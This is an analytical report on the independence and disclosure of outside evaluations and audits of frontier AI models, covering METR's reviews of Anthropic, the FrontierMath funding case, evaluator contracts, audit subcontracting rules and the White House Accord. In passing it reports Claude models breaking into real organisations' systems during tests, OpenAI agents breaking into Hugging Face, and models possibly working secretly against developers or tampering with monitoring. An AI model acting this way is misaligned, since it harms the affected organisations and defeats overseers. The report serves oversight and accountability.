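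The developer's staff normally write a system card's summary of an outside test. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. His criticism was about the companies' culture and isn't evidence that OpenAI misreported any particular test.

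### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. METR reviewed two sections of it under different terms.

On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. The three METR staff disclosed that they had read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method, but did not change its conclusions.

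The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That is decent evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress criticism here, though nobody outside METR can tell whether the veto made the reviewers more cautious.

An unredacted review can still rest on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers disclosed this, but readers could not check the examples.

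METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, alongside a longer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much better access this time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR received extensive internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

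METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

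The number of redactions in a review is a poor measure of how much the evaluator saw. The October review had fewer redactions than the other, which makes it look more open, but it was based on a single document.

The timing could also have misled readers about how much access the October reviewers had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The October reviewers had begun earlier and did not have that access, and they said so. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise described the November study as separate from the new arrangement, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

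The Risk Report also has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. That review counts as Anthropic's work, since an organisation's work includes the output of the machines it runs.

### Where the accounts differ

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative in a staff survey that formed part of its evidence. It also criticised the survey's small sample and framing.

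METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. A press release saying "METR agreed with our assessment" would therefore be true but quite misleading. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what Anthropic had first written.

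Sometimes the developer doesn't name the evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic attributes all four tests to "the same evaluation partner". It also blamed a partner's configuration error in its October filing with the SEC, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* identifies the partner as the security firm Irregular. OpenAI did name Irregular when it described a similar failure in tests of its own models.

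Anthropic writes that its partner "built" the tests, while OpenAI writes that Irregular "was running" them. Anthropic may have run Irregular's tests on its own systems. It evidently had the transcripts, since it searched about 141,000 of them for such incidents, but an evaluator could have handed them over, so this doesn't settle who ran the tests.

That first search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, then widened its search to 481 million. METR has since agreed to investigate all four incidents, so one evaluator will examine tests that another designed.

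### The FrontierMath case

Readers may know who designed a test without knowing who paid for it. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

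Few people noticed the change until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then said that a contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, and Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

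Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50. A set that small provides only a rough check. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems would get between 7 and 18 of the 50 right (14 to 36 per cent) about 95 per cent of the time. If training on the other solutions had raised a model's score from 18 to 25 per cent, testing it on the 50 problems would probably not have revealed this.

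The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the result isn't good evidence of cheating. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the solutions. But the December score had seemed impressive partly because the test appeared to come from an organisation with no ties to OpenAI.

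| Work | Designed by | Run by | Access or data from | Written up by | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse tests of gpt-oss | OpenAI, with outside advice | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Full, as publisher |
| METR's October review | METR | METR | Anthropic's internal report | METR | Veto and redaction |
| METR's November review | METR | METR | Anthropic's internal data and staff | METR | Redaction |
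| Security tests of Claude | Irregular | Possibly Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Full, as publisher |
| o3's December score on FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI's money | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Full, and its contract limited what Epoch could disclose |

### What testing agreements allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. It called them illustrative, so individual contracts may differ. Under these terms, evaluators may use their results for non-commercial research, but they must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, though the quoted clause doesn't limit the reasons OpenAI may refuse approval.

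The confidentiality clause covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date, including "versions and snapshots". If C tests an early checkpoint and OpenAI improves the model in response, C's results from the checkpoint would still be confidential after the improved version goes on sale. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

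Confidential information also includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator bound by that clause couldn't have told readers that OpenAI had to approve its report. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the terms, but outsiders could learn of them only because it chose to do so.

When evaluators need a developer's approval to publish, the published record is hard to interpret because readers can't tell how many reports went unpublished, or why. If three evaluators praise a model and a fourth publishes nothing, the fourth may have found nothing interesting, run out of time or failed to get approval.

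OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. By default, evaluators get models that are public or close to release, but OpenAI has given some of them versions without safeguards or let them read a model's reasoning. Its May 2026 playbook advises evaluators on what to report, including the claim under test, the system, the budget and the checks for cheating. The playbook doesn't cover payment or conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could follow all its recommendations without telling readers who funded the work.

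Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers in Anthropic's newer arrangements with evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions. METR is in the third, and six of its employees have company hardware, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The term "independent evaluator" can therefore cover organisations that need Anthropic's permission to publish as well as those that don't.

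More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations proposed stricter terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

| Term | OpenAI, November 2025 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Forum's letter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offered to all; never depends on results | METR takes no fee but receives free access and tokens | No payment that depends on findings |
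| Access | Public or nearly finished models, with more where needed | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Equal to that of highly privileged staff, except for customers' and other third parties' data |
| Conflicts of interest | No term in the published excerpts | Evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it | No ownership by an AI developer and no other significant business with one |
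| Publication | Needs OpenAI's written approval | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly dispute | Time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons |

None of these terms fully removes the developer's influence, because the developer still chooses its evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as lopsided. An evaluator that accepts no money may still want access to the next model, and METR uses the tokens it receives for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading developers to pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer, but it wouldn't determine who gets access.

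### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Evaluators complete a checklist that includes confirming that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over them, disclosing relevant equity stakes, and stating whether any of their staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The nonprofit evaluators METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

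*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many loopholes in the standard. The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time, so it misses recent employees, former consultants and people with a job offer. One member of METR's team for the November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer to the question was "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway, and Bak-Coleman links to that disclosure.

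In another of Bak-Coleman's examples, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI along with Anthropic, Google and Meta. The report's checklist does not include his previous job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

These examples show that an evaluator can complete the checklist honestly and still omit ties that readers would want to know about. They don't show that any of those ties changed a finding. Evaluators need people who understand how the developers work, and former employees are an obvious source. Bak-Coleman's suggested fix, a longer disclosure period, seems to have little downside because evaluators could still hire them.

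### When an evaluator's owners change

An evaluator's independence can also end after a developer has announced it. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that their agreement would let developers have Scale test their models once and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad.

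Four months later, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, without voting rights, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale was supposed to test many developers' models, and one of those developers was now its largest outside owner. Scale had not been fully independent before the deal either, since it sold training data to several of the same companies.

If Scale had tested an OpenAI model, AEF-1 would have required Scale to disclose Meta's stake. It would not have barred the test, because its rule on control applies to the developer under evaluation, not its competitors. If Scale had tested a Meta model, the parties could have argued about whether a 49 per cent non-voting stake amounts to financial control.

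In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025, but Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over it.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture agreed to buy in January 2026. A month earlier, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell services based on it. If that partnership continues, Accenture would appear to fail the Forum's condition against other significant business with the developer.

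Investigators should check who owned an evaluator on the date of the test. The evaluator's current website may name a different owner, or may still call the evaluator independent when it no longer is.

### What surveys of disclosure found

The cases above come from a few prominent companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and colleagues, November 2025) is broader. It examines 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release, covering subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices. It also draws on interviews with developers. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas it had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

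The study also found that only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from or who moderated content for them. The interviews suggested that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless a customer or regulator wants them. The study did not cover tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, so its findings may not apply to the system cards of the largest companies.

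The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 41, down from 58 in the previous edition, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The index's individual indicators are more useful than the total score for identifying who did the work. In the index's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI disclosed neither its main sources of new human-made training data nor the instructions it gave them. But a company may score the point without identifying its suppliers. The researchers' guidance includes a sample answer that lists an internal team and "an external vendor, A".

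### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of third-party evaluators' involvement. The statute doesn't require them to name the evaluators, disclose payments or say who could approve the results, so a summary such as "An outside firm reviewed our biological tests" might be enough.

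Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If A claimed that C had tested a frontier model when C had only read a draft, the state's attorney general might have grounds to sue.

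The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must have qualified independent external evaluators test them. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for evaluators early enough and found none. They must tell the AI Office which evaluators they chose and why, or why they used none, and supply any available evaluator reports, subject to confidentiality agreements.

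Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know who tested a model when its users don't. The criteria for qualified, independent evaluators are still partly undecided. The AI Office held a workshop on them, and the Commission summarises it in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

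### The case for confidentiality

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information about tests. A full account of how someone got a model to help with a biological weapon would be useful to others attempting the same thing. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness, but UK AISI points out that it also accepts "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because they may end up in later models' training data.

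Commercial secrets are a harder case because, as Reuters reports, information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property is sometimes also relevant to a model's risks. McCandlish defended Anthropic's November redactions on commercial and safety grounds. He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up its research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

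The safety argument for redaction is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it, because the same redaction would protect Anthropic's business even if it protected no one else. METR's right to dispute redactions publicly partly remedies this, since METR has seen the missing text and can tell readers whether it matters.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusted evaluators are enough. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Readers can rely on an accountant's opinion of a company's books because the profession has settled rules for reaching it. Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that nobody can develop them if everyone has to rely on evaluators' private judgement.

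Developers have little security or trade-secret reason to conceal who designed a test, who ran it, who paid for it and who could veto the report. A competitor would learn little about how to build a model from the fact that Irregular wrote a hacking test. Exceptions include an evaluator that thieves would target if they knew it held an unreleased model. The developer could usually protect such an evaluator by withholding its name until the model is public, while disclosing immediately that the developer paid for the test and that the result needed its approval.

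## Rules for audits that several firms carry out

Even when an evaluator discloses its funding and its contract with the developer, readers may not know who did the testing, because the evaluator may have hired another organisation to do it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a lead auditor, the organisation that answers for a whole audit, could be merely a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the real work.

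Few people know how to audit the most advanced AI models, and many of them recently worked for the companies that need auditing. In their discussion of conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues say such people should normally wait before auditing a former employer. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. A firm could abuse that exception by naming an independent lead and having the former employees do all the work.

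Suppose A hires C to audit the safety of its model. C has no ties to A, but none of its three staff has tested a model for dangerous abilities. C pays another firm, E, to design and run every test, then publishes the report under its own name. E's founders left A last month and still own shares in it. A reader who checks only C's owners, funding and staff will miss E's ties to A.

Subcontracting is often a good idea because a full audit may need experts in biology, computer security and corporate governance as well as AI, and few organisations employ all of them. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability, warned that demand for evaluators who are both qualified and highly independent could exceed supply.

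### What a lead auditor would have to do

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to coordinate the subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, tests, conclusions and report. If the developer has separately hired a security firm, the lead should still see that firm's findings and check that neither assessment has left out something the other was assumed to cover.

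Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit. Others working on the audit could own shares but would have to disclose them. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are few leading developers to audit.

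They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, partly because of the front problem. C would then find it harder to blame E for a bad test. The disclosure rule would reveal the founders' shares in A, but only if C admitted that E was involved. Even with both rules, a reader wouldn't learn that E had done all the testing unless the report showed how the work was divided.

### What an auditor sees at each assurance level

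Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Evidence the auditor sees | Typical length | Who does the audit | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of the model, an organisation chart, and the developer's own statements about training | Weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the developer hides |
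| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, and interviews with staff | Months | One or more accredited organisations, possibly with subcontractors | Problems outside the samples, and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Every model's internals, the training data, detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin, and internal messages about safety | Several years | Several accredited auditors and their subcontractors | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
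| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware, and unannounced visits | Continuous | One or more lead auditors, many subcontractors, and probably a government | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, auditors largely rely on the developer's account of who trained the model and how. At the second, they can compare that account with logs and interviews. They also repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

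Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered only the first level immediately achievable. They expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026, and the third and fourth no earlier than 2027.

The levels describe how closely somebody examined the developer, not which firm did so. The front problem could get worse at the higher levels, because those audits involve more subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at the third level, an oversight body receive the unredacted report and be able to inspect the audit itself. That body could ask for C's contract with E and both firms' timesheets.

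### Lead auditors in US financial auditing

Accountants have dealt with the same problem for decades. A large company may have subsidiaries in dozens of countries, and its auditor usually pays local firms to examine some of them. Even firms that share a global brand are generally separate legal entities.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. In 2010, its staff warned about US firms that issued audit reports on companies operating almost entirely abroad. In some cases, another firm or hired assistants had done most or all of the work, and the US firm had not supervised them properly.

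Under PCAOB standards that apply to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2024, the partner in charge must decide whether the firm participates enough in the audit to act as lead auditor. The partner considers the importance of the part of the company that the firm audits, the risk that this part contains serious errors, and the extent to which the firm supervises the other firms. The standards set no minimum share of audit hours for the lead auditor.

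The lead auditor must also look into the other firms' skills and independence. It tells them in writing what to examine and which risks it has identified, reviews the procedures they plan to use, and gets written confirmation that they followed its instructions. C could hardly do this for E's tests without understanding them.

A lead auditor can instead divide responsibility by stating in its report that another firm audited part of the company. If such firms together audit more than half of the company's assets or revenue, the lead auditor's own role is ordinarily too small for it to serve as lead.

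### Form AP and the 5 per cent threshold

The public can see some of this division of work in Form AP, which the lead auditor files with the PCAOB, normally within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing with the SEC. The form names the partner in charge and every other accounting firm that contributed at least 5 per cent of the total audit hours. The lead auditor can give each firm's share as an exact percentage or a range. For smaller contributors, the form gives only their number and their combined share.

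Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours, of which the lead firm works 300, a second firm 650 and a third firm 50. The second and third firms must both be named on the form, because their shares are 65 per cent and 5 per cent, and 5 per cent is the minimum for being named. Readers can work out that the lead did only 30 per cent of the work. That gives them good reason to ask whether it was a front, though the lead might have handled the riskiest accounts and supervised the rest carefully.

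Small changes to the example can hide a good deal.

| Change to the example | What Form AP shows |
|---|---|
| None | Second firm named at 65%, third firm named at 5% |
| The third firm works 49 hours | Second firm named at 65%, one unnamed firm at 4.9% |
| Fourteen firms share the 650 hours equally | Third firm named at 5%, 14 unnamed firms with a combined 65% |
| The second firm is an outside specialist, not an accounting firm | Third firm named at 14%, and no mention of the specialist |

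The last row matters most for AI. Form AP leaves out specialists whom the lead auditor engages but doesn't employ, such as property valuers, and excludes their hours from the total. In the last row, the form would therefore cover only 350 hours, and the lead firm would appear to have done 86 per cent of the work (300 out of 350). In an audit of an AI model, outside specialists could run all the important tests, so a similar form with the same exclusion would omit E completely.

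The form also depends on staff recording their hours honestly, and lead auditors may estimate hours when they don't have the actual figures. The PCAOB set the 5 per cent threshold in the original rule, adopted in 2015. In November 2024, it voted to add measures of staffing and workload to the form, but it withdrew the plan in February 2025 before the SEC had approved it.

### Whether naming people improves audits

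Brundage and colleagues write that making lead auditors sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. The evidence is less clear than that.

Britain requires the partner in charge of a company's audit to sign the report personally, on behalf of the firm, for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change, and used foreign companies as a control group to separate the rule's effect from general trends.

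Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. One sign is the size of "abnormal accruals", accounting adjustments larger than expected for a company's business. Managers can use them to make profits look better. After the British rule took effect, abnormal accruals shrank, and fewer companies only just reached an earnings target. Auditors also expressed formal reservations about the accounts more often. Audit fees rose, perhaps because partners did more work once their names were on the report, or because they charged more for the personal risk.

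In 2009, the PCAOB also considered requiring signatures. Accountants objected, partly because they feared it would expose individual partners to more lawsuits. The PCAOB eventually settled for requiring firms to name the partner on Form AP, starting in early 2017.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the first audits under that rule. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, if the share of accounts with errors fell from 10 to 7 per cent among affected companies and from 10 to 8 per cent among the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of one percentage point. They tried several comparison groups and measures of quality, and found little evidence that audits had improved or that fees had changed.

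Two differences between the two countries could explain these results. A British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name appears on a separate form that many investors never open. American partners had also faced PCAOB inspections for more than a decade, so publishing their names may not have added much pressure.

Timing is another possible explanation. The first signed British reports came out during the financial crisis, when auditors everywhere had reason to be more careful. Comparing British companies with foreign ones removes this effect only if the crisis changed audits by about the same amount in each country. The American study covered the period just after the rule began, and partners may respond more once investors have had several years to compare partners' records.

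The British result is encouraging but weak support for requiring signatures on AI audits. AI auditors have no equivalent of the PCAOB inspecting their work, so a signature might change their behaviour more than it did in the United States. But a signature puts pressure on an auditor only if somebody can later show that the audit was bad, which is harder to do for a model's safety than for a company's accounts. Neither study tested whether naming the other firms in an audit deters a firm from acting as a front.

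### Laboratories and certifiers

Testing laboratories also subcontract, and their rules address the front problem more directly. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence, requires a laboratory to tell the customer which work an outside provider will do and get the customer's approval. The laboratory must also set criteria for choosing and monitoring these providers. Its report must clearly identify any results that came from them, but doesn't have to name the providers.

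The standard also does not allow a laboratory to claim to meet it for work it continually outsources. If C were an accredited laboratory and always paid E to run its tests for dangerous abilities, C could not include those tests in its accreditation. C could still send E an occasional test when its own equipment broke down.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products. Under the 2012 edition, a certifier may outsource testing or inspection to bodies that meet the relevant standard (ISO/IEC 17025 for testing). The certifier must take responsibility for the outsourced work, have a binding contract that covers confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and tell the client in advance so the client can object.

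The certifier must make the final decision itself. At least one person who took no part in the evaluation must decide whether to issue the certificate, and that person must work for the certifier or an organisation it controls. A certifier acting as a front could meet this requirement by approving whatever the subcontractor recommends, so the rule is more useful if the person deciding knows enough to disagree.

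### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an outside check of some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Organisations approved by a national authority, called notified bodies, carry out these checks. Article 33 allows a notified body to subcontract specific tasks if the subcontractor meets the same requirements as the notified body, including those on independence, and the provider of the AI system agrees. The notified body must inform the authority and take full responsibility for the work.

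The notified body must also keep, for five years after the subcontracting ends, its assessment of the subcontractor's qualifications and the records of the subcontractor's work. The authority can ask to see them. An investigator could learn a lot from these records, but the public can't normally read them. Notified bodies must publish a list of their subsidiaries, but they don't have to list their subcontractors.

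Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough expertise of its own to evaluate the work others do for it, which is perhaps the best protection against a front. C would fail this requirement if its three employees could not tell a good experiment from a bad one.

These articles don't cover evaluators of general-purpose models. Their conditions also wouldn't stop a provider from approving a subcontractor because it expects a favourable result. The consent requirement mainly protects the provider, for example from a subcontractor that works for a competitor. The independence rules and the authority's right to see the records protect everyone else.

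### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). It is about a page long and not legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside assessment, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

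Each company agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force, the White House announced that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Reuters reports. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

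A company can meet that deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check are ready.

The Accord does not identify the auditors or set technical standards for their work, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that the government isn't appointing a common auditor either. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and might benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism fits the Accord's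 published wording.

The four commitments also contain no rule on subcontracting. If C signed a contract with one of these companies, passed all the work to E and told nobody, the company would still have hired an external auditor by the deadline. The company might forbid this in its contract with C, but it has no duty to publish it.

### What OpenAI has announced

OpenAI has given the most detail about who might do the work. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI said their work would support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It isn't clear whether any of the four is also the external auditor that OpenAI must hire by 31 December.

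ITPro reports that each firm has a different task. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will carry out two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment.

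The division of work is therefore fairly clear, but the published descriptions don't identify a lead auditor. If a serious problem falls outside all four tasks, each assessor can truthfully say that it wasn't part of their task. Brundage and colleagues' proposal would make one organisation responsible for noticing that nobody had covered it.

Goodfire's role is also hard to reconcile with an independent audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. If Goodfire helps OpenAI correct a model's behaviour, another organisation should judge whether the correction worked.

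In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. This approval would make a secret subcontractor less likely and should leave a list of names that an investigator could compare with the assessor's payroll. It also lets OpenAI turn away people it expects to be critical. The EU's consent rule carries the same risk, but under that rule an authority can examine the arrangement.

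Apollo's access to OpenAI doesn't exactly match any one assurance level. Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI and see training data and unreleased models, which resembles the second level. But that level also involves interviews with staff from several departments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment.

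Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord, but not Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Both judgements seem right, since the Accord requires so little.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR might count towards Anthropic's commitment, but METR takes no fee, so Anthropic has not "hired" it in the usual sense. The White House statement, as reported by Reuters, does not name an auditor for any of the six companies.

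### When the subcontractor is a machine

An evaluator may also pass much of its work to AI agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. Mother Jones reports that the investigators had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked important details or was wrong.

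The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but a form that divides an audit by human hours would not show how much of the agents' analysis people had checked. Readers would also need to know if the agents ran on the developer's own model, because the company under investigation would then have supplied the model that produced the analysis.

State law may eventually settle some of these questions. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California passed laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors, and that Illinois requires safety audits. A process that examined only the lead auditor would miss C's arrangement with E. The Accord's signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could require each audit report to name every organisation that took part, including technical specialists, and state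 its share of the work and any AI agents it used.
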